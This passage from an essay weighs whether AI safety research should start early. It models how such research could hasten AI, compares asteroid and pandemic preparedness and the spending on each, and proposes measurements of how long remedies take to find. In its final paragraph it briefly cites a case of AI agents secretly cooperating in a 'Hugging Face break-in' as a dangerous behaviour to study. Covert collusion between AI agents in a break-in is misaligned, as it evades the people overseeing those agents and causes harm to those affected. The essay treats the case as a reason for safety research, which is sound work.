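If research that starts now brings AI forward by *s* years, its chance of being ready in time is 1 − *F*(*L* + *s*). Research that starts *d* years later without bringing AI forward has a chance of 1 − *F*(*L* + *d*). Roughly, then, starting now is still better if *s* is less than *d*. In the first invented example, the research would have to bring AI forward by ten years to cancel the benefit of starting ten years earlier.

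That is a demanding condition for the field as a whole, but an individual project could fail it. Suppose starting a project now rather than a year later saves only that year, while its results help every company build stronger models two years sooner. Delaying the project or keeping its results private would be better. Tests for dangerous abilities seem less likely to have this problem than methods that make a model better at following instructions, though a company may also use a test to find out what to improve.

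### Asteroids, pandemics and what they cost

Governments have paid to prepare for asteroid impacts without knowing of any asteroid that will hit Earth. In September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid's moon that posed no danger to Earth. The collision shortened the moon's orbit by about half an hour. In October 2026, NASA was still building NEO Surveyor, its next telescope for finding asteroids (NASA, 2026).

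These preparations come so early because a small change in an asteroid's speed takes years to move it far off course. A change of two centimetres a second would move it about 630 kilometres after one year and about 6,300 kilometres, roughly the radius of the Earth, after ten, though real orbits make the calculation more complicated. The push works only if people find the asteroid in time, so the searches have to come first.

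Asteroid defence is a better precedent for steady research than for an all-out effort. NASA searches the sky and has tested one method of deflection, but no country keeps a fleet of interceptors ready. This is close to Hanson's few watchers. However, asteroids are not becoming more dangerous each year, and astronomers found 2024 YR4 eight years before its possible impact. People who think AI could give much less warning have reason to prepare earlier.

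Pandemics are more like AI than asteroids are, because nobody knows which pathogen will come next. Before 2020, researchers had spent years studying messenger RNA and the spike proteins of other coronaviruses. Volunteers received the first doses of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine about two months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The earlier research helped because it applied to a whole family of threats. Preparation can also fall short. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two best-prepared countries, and very large numbers of people then died in both.

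Spending on the three threats is hard to compare. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) reports a proposal for the whole agency, and asteroid defence gets only a small part of its budget. DART cost about $325 million. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that pandemic preparedness needed about $31 billion a year, about $10 billion of it unfunded. In 2023 the UK Government put an initial £100 million into the AI safety taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute.

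None of those figures is a current yearly total for its field, so they cannot show which threat gets the most money. A total for AI safety would be especially hard to define, because work that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, and a company could count almost any share of that work as safety spending. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, and one per cent of that would pay for three missions like DART every year.

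Even without a comparison, a government can ask whether a programme would be worth its price. Suppose a five-year programme costs $1 billion a year and prevents the 12 million expected deaths in the earlier example. That is about $400 per life. If the estimate of deaths is a thousand times too high, the cost is about $400,000 per life, still far below the $10 million or more that American regulators commonly use to value a life. But this calculation holds only if nobody would begin for ten years without the programme. Many people are already working on AI safety, so another billion dollars would achieve less, though it would achieve more if spent on problems that nobody else is studying.

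### What would show that early research pays

Researchers could begin by testing safety methods published three or four years ago on new models and measuring how many still work. If 80% of methods survived each new generation of models, about a third would survive five generations, compared with about 3% if only half survived each time. The result would show how far ahead it makes sense to work, and whether the problem Ord called nearsightedness is still as serious as he thought in 2014.

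They could also repeat an old project from scratch with today's AI tools. If work that once took a team two years now took two months, saving money for later would look more attractive, unless the new team was faster mainly because it already knew the answer. If the work still took most of the two years, that would favour starting early, because AI probably could not speed up the slow part.

Outside reviewers could test whether safety research hastens AI by recording which safety methods companies adopt in their products and how much those methods improve scores on ordinary tasks. Funders could then favour kinds of research that improve control more than capability.

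The most useful number to measure would be *L*. For each dangerous behaviour they discover, developers could record how long it takes to find a remedy and whether the remedy still works in the next generation of models. The agents' secret cooperation in the Hugging Face break-in would be a good first case. If companies usually found lasting remedies within months, Hanson's plan of waiting for signs would be much safer than it looks now. If remedies usually took longer than the gap between model generations, research that began only after a warning would come too late, even if the warning were clear.
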